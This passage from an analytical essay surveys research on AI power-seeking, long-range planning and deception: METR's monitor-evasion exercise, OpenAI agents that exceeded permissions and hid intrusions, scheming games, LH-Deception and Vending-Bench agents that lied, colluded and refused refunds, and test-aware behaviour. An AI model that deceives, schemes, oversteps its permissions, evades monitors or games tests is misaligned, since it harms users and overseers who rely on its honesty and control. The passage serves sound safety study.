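The number of attempts matters too. A plan with a one-in-10,000 chance of working has a 63% chance of working at least once in 10,000 independent attempts. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every copy of the model tries the plan and nobody reacts to the thousands of failures. But a company that runs millions of agent sessions can't treat a success rate of 0.01% as zero.

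Once a developer can no longer count on a model being unable to seek power, it has to rely on evidence about the model's goals or on limiting the model's access. METR looked at monitoring as part of the second approach. The most advanced models still needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of spotting a plan. To test monitoring, a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

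### Do long tasks fail in a consistent direction?

The instrumental argument assumes that a system holds on to its goal over many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested something close to this. If models fail because they are pursuing the wrong goal, their errors should be much the same from run to run. If they lose their way, the errors should vary. The researchers ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

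$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats across runs, variance is the part that changes between runs, and "error-incoherence" is variance as a share of the total error. The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, using multiple-choice questions, software bugs from SWE-bench and questionnaires about safety.

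The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs of above-average length were less consistent in their errors than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. When asked repeatedly about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time. This is only weak evidence against a stable drive to survive, since questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to behaviour.

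Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions but slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems' failures on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The measure is narrower than that conclusion. Take a single software test that the model's code passes with probability $p$, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is

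$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p.$$

For a single test, error-incoherence is just the pass rate, so a failure counts as incoherent if another run would probably have succeeded. If an agent behaved well in 99 runs and seized control of a server in the hundredth, its error-incoherence would be 0.99, however well it had planned the seizure.

The LessWrong user RobertM made a similar objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model that makes very few errors can have a high score because those errors are inconsistent, and it might still be extremely good at pursuing a harmful goal. In a reply, the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the results' implications, especially for superintelligence.

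*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the effect of length may come from the questions. Longer reasoning can make more answer options look plausible, whichever model is answering. This is a fair objection to the multiple-choice results, but it fits the software results less well, where longer runs had more actions and no answer options. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single figure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

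Hägele and colleagues have good evidence that failures vary more between runs as tasks get longer. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they say that consistent error could dominate when developers train a model on a poorly specified objective. METR's observations of agents suggest that this already happens to some extent. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived users or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. An agent may therefore have a consistent tendency to cut corners even if the way it fails at a task is quite random.

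### Long-range planning or persistence?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that sometimes exceeded its permissions during long tasks, which led the company to pause internal access to it. A later report, covered in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), describes agents that broke into company systems during internal tests and sometimes tried to hide it.

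The behavior OpenAI described in July mostly fits persistence. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user, while this one kept looking for a way to complete its assignment. It was also worse at remembering instructions late in a long run, and training it to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. An agent like this only has to try something else each time it gets stuck, which doesn't require planning far ahead.

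OpenAI also warns that each action can look acceptable by itself while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. Arranging such a sequence takes some planning as well as persistence, even if the purpose is only to finish the current task. Agents that cooperate and conceal what they did, as in the August report, may be planning even further ahead, but concealment can also be a quick reaction to the risk of failing a task.

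An agent that gathered access before it had any use for it, or kept it after the task was over, would be stronger evidence of long-range power-seeking. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Its review came before the August report and would have missed any agent that hid such behaviour successfully, but METR also found that agents were poor at stealth, which makes it less likely that there were many hidden cases.

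The two explanations call for different precautions. If an agent oversteps only to finish its task, clearer instructions, tighter permissions and an easy way to report that it is stuck should remove much of the motive. These measures would help less with an agent whose goal outlasts the task, because it would still have a reason to seek more access after finishing. Persistence can be dangerous even without such a goal, since an agent that keeps getting past restrictions may end up with a lot of access it never planned to acquire.

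## What does planning ability imply about deception over many steps?

The OpenAI agents that broke into company systems and then hid it may have planned to hide it, or may have lied on the spot because the truth would have ended the task. Such a lie takes almost no planning, so a planning score is weak evidence of whether a model could tell one. The score is more informative about deceptions that have to hold up under weeks of questions, because those take more planning.

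*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs, whatever produced it. The paper calls deception strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance that objective, and selects its output for that reason. In one example, a model tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may lack the facts, it may be agreeing with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. Only the third case is strategic, and it doesn't require planning more than one step ahead.

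### Three lengths of deception

| What it takes | One false statement | A deception kept up through a conversation | A scheme across many actions or sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Almost none | Expecting the next few questions | Ordering actions so that later ones don't expose earlier ones |
| Memory | The fact to hide | Everything said so far, usually still in the model's context | Notes that outlast the session, and a record of who heard what |
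| Knowledge of the situation | What the listener already knows | What the listener could check before the end | What many people could find out over weeks |
| Modelling of others' beliefs | Little | One listener's beliefs as they change | Several people's beliefs, and what they tell one another |

The survey *AI Deception* defines sustained deception as a series of signals that keeps someone's beliefs away from the truth in a way that benefits the sender. The definition doesn't require a plan, so separate lies, each told on the spot, also qualify if together they keep the person misled.

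### Hiding a deadline

Suppose someone has to sell a van by Friday because they are moving abroad on Saturday. A buyer who knew this would wait until Thursday and offer less. The seller writes, "I'm in no hurry," which is a single false statement and needs no plan.

The buyer then asks why the van is for sale, whether the price will still stand next month, and whether a test drive on Tuesday would suit. Each answer has to agree with the earlier ones and with anything the buyer can check, such as the advert or the "to let" sign outside the seller's flat. With $k$ statements and $f$ checkable facts, the number of places where a contradiction could appear is

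$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + kf.$$

Four statements and two facts give 14. If the negotiation drags on to 20 statements and five facts, there are 290.

This makes the job look harder than it is, because the seller doesn't have to compare every pair. The seller can get most answers right by following one rule, which is to answer as someone without a deadline would. The rule stops working when the seller has to act. Someone with no deadline would agree to a test drive next Tuesday, but this seller will be abroad by then and has to plan how to close the sale before Tuesday without seeming to rush.

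The seller could also not mention the deadline, and would then have no false statement to keep consistent. All 50 deception benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for invented content, but only 18% test for omissions like this.

### Tests that last one conversation

*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B in two games. In both games, each model tried to mislead a model from a different family.

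In the first game, the model plays Maya, a consultant advising a tourist who wants authentic Hawaiian food. One restaurant serves it, and the other pays Maya a 20% commission. The deception succeeds if the tourist picks the restaurant that pays. When prompted to steer the tourist there, most models nearly always succeeded, though GPT-4o did worse in some conditions.

Without that instruction, when the tourist fully trusted Maya and there was a record of past consultations, three of the four models deceived the tourist in most trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85%. When the tourist was warier, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama attempted deception in at most half of the trials, but those attempts succeeded at least 95% of the time.

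In the second game, the model learns that it is misaligned and that another AI will decide whether to deploy or terminate it. It can confess to this evaluator or try to deceive it. Pham ran about 20 to 40 rounds per model. All four models chose to deceive in every round, with or without an instruction to do so, and only Llama ever failed to fool the evaluator.

The word "unprompted" fits these results only loosely. Even without the instruction to deceive, the first prompt described Maya as a blogger whom people had criticised for recommending only her sponsors, and it instructed the model to balance business needs with reputation. The second prompt gave the model a misaligned character and a score for each outcome. A model that played its part well would deceive people in both games. Each game also depends on one decision in one conversation, so the results provide very little evidence about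 long-range planning.

In December 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran six tests on six models. In each test, the model had a goal, could use tools, and came across information that gave it a reason to scheme. Five of the models schemed in at least one test. When the researchers questioned OpenAI's o1 afterwards, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers.

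That deception lasts through a conversation, which the first game doesn't test. But the tasks were still short, typically requiring a model to read a few files, take a few actions and answer some questions in one session, for a single objective. In a 2025 follow-up, Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 to recognise and refuse covert behaviour, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests.

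### A project with fourteen linked tasks

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer test, in which a model works as a consultant to a start-up on 14 linked tasks, from estimating the market to writing the final launch plan. A second model supervises and can send work back, with up to three attempts per task, so a run has between 14 and 42 exchanges. Random events add pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrives within two weeks. Afterwards, a third model reads the whole record and marks each exchange as deceptive or not, with a severity from 0 to 4.

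Eleven models completed 20 runs each. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Share of exchanges marked deceptive | Average severity of those exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 1.9 |
| o3 | 41% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65% | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79% | 2.8 |

Planning ability doesn't explain these differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 155 of the 360 competition planning tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' tests and DeepSeek R1 solved 157, but R1's deception rate in the deception study was more than two and a half times Gemini's. The two studies may have used different versions of R1. DeepSeek V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training, had the highest deception rate of all. Most of the deception consisted of invented information, and a weaker model may invent more because it can't do the work.

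Incentives affected how often the models deceived. In the two models Xu and colleagues examined more closely, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1, deception rose as pressure went from low to high. At the highest level, GPT-4o's rate fell again because it tended to respond with a statement about being honest and reliable.

The researchers argue that a test has to be long to catch deception that unfolds over time. Their comparison gives this only modest support. An auditor that saw the whole record found 7.1% more deceptive exchanges than one that saw only the step after each event. If the first auditor found everything the second did, about 93% of the deception was visible in that step. At most 12.6% of the extra cases involved omissions or false statements that came several turns later, which is less than 1% of the total.

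Xu and colleagues also describe "chains of deception", in which a model drifts from its instructions and eventually makes something up unless the supervisor corrects it. In one run, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to specify the round when citing a document. Gemini kept getting this wrong, then claimed to have "internalized" the requirement. This looks more like covering up a small failure than carrying out a plan.

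### Lying in simulated businesses

A Vending-Bench 2 run takes thousands of messages, which leaves far more time for a plan. Andon Labs gives the agent tools for notes and reminders and tells it in the prompt that only its final bank balance will count, but does not tell it to lie.

Models often misremember prices, so a false statement isn't necessarily a lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was still in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. The table lists the balances alongside the conduct that Andon Labs reports, and adds details about Claude Opus 5 from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

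| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, joined or proposed price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected every cartel |
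| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices |

The models with the highest and lowest balances in this table are the only ones without reported lies. Lying may still have helped some of the others, since a supplier matched at least one invented quote. But a model can do well in this test without lying, and a high balance isn't evidence that it lied.

Dishonest conduct has also come and gone between versions from the same company. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fixed prices and lied about paying refunds, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. The later Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally inclined to collude would show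 a gap this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent its rivals about six times as many emails, so it had more opportunities to collude. It still earned less than Opus 4.7 and came last in the Arena.

### Did the models plan their lies?

Most of the published examples of deception fit in a single email. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda. Its supplier had turned down a request for lower prices, so the model told another supplier that it was already paying the lower price of $1.00, 13 steps after it had paid $1.35. On day 200 of another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. It also said it had bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. These lies were deliberate, and the second took some arithmetic, but neither needed preparation or a follow-up.

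Grok 4.7 came closer to sustained deception. It sometimes received duplicate shipments, and it wrote a policy in its notes of not telling suppliers about them. An agent rereads its notes, so a single decision can guide its behavior for months. The policy is still very simple, much like the van seller's rule.

The most far-sighted example involves power more than deception. Fable 5 planned to supply a rival with goods until the rival depended on it, and then to control the rival's prices. The plan requires several moves in the right order, and the benefits of the early moves come only later.

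Evaluators could get better evidence by changing when a lie gets exposed. They could run the same negotiation several times, telling the agent each time whether the supplier will discover false quotes after one message, one month or six months. An agent is probably looking far ahead if it lies less even when exposure is six months away, but not if it lies less only when exposure is immediate.

### Planning that a model does not write out

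Much of this evidence comes from reasoning, notes and emails that the models wrote. Pham, for instance, could count only the tactics that appeared in written reasoning. But a model can also plan without writing the plan down. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, it chose an ending for the second line and then composed the line to reach it. Before the model began that line, its internal activity already represented a word that could end it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line that led to a different ending.

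That is real planning, but only a few words ahead. A language model produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, so if a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to pass intermediate results through the text it writes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in December 2025 by making models answer maths problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a person about three and a half minutes. METR estimated the equivalent figure at 5 hours 20 minutes when the same model could reason at length and use tools.

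The ratio of about 90 is rough, because the two sets of tasks differ and Greenblatt had a model estimate the human times. Greenblatt also found that the limit without written reasoning was doubling about every nine months, so current models can probably do more.

A long deception doesn't necessarily need a long hidden plan. The model rereads the conversation at each step, so it could work out a simple rule, such as the van seller's, each time without ever writing it down. Rebuilding a scheme at every step is much harder if it has many branches, different stories for different people, and actions that must wait for the right moment. For now, a model would probably have to put much of such a scheme into its reasoning or notes, where a person or a monitoring program could read it.

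Even so, written reasoning is an incomplete record. Shi and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, sometimes only because training rewarded plausible-sounding explanations.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. Anthropic has measured how often its models realise this, using tools that read a model's internal state. In 43% of the transcripts from automated behaviour tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the Mythos results and objects that Anthropic hardly reports whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

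peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in a task that tempts models to cheat, by adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The model may also have read the line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, which is different from behaving well only under observation. Apollo and OpenAI found a similar effect in their 2025 study, where models took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, and more when they made them less aware.

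Recognizing a test can also make a model act less honestly. In a Vending-Bench run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It might treat real customers better, so a test can overstate a model's dishonesty as well as understate it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort the measurement of strategy. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 remembered the research paper about Vending-Bench and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were traps. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Its poor result may partly reflect doubt that the market was real, which can't be distinguished from poor strategy by looking only at its balance.

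### What a planning score can rule out

A model can score low on planning and still deceive successfully over a few steps. GPT-4o got only 20% of the whole plans right in the Agent Planning Benchmark, yet it fooled the evaluator in every round of Pham's second game. A low score can help rule out a scheme that depends on many actions in the right order, but only if the model was trying its best on the planning test.

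A high score removes that obstacle, but no planning test measures how often a model would choose to lie. GPT-6 Astra has the best balance in the table and no reported lies. Five runs can't show that it never lies, since a model that lied in 45% of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing five without a lie.

Planning further ahead can give an agent a reason not to lie. Suppose a false quote saves an agent $35 a week, but exposure would cost it $1,000 in lost business. If the risk of exposure is 2% a week, the expected weekly loss is $20 and the lie is profitable, but at 5% the expected loss is $50, more than the lie saves. An agent that considers only the next order will lie in both cases, while a better planner with the same goal will lie only when the risk is low enough.
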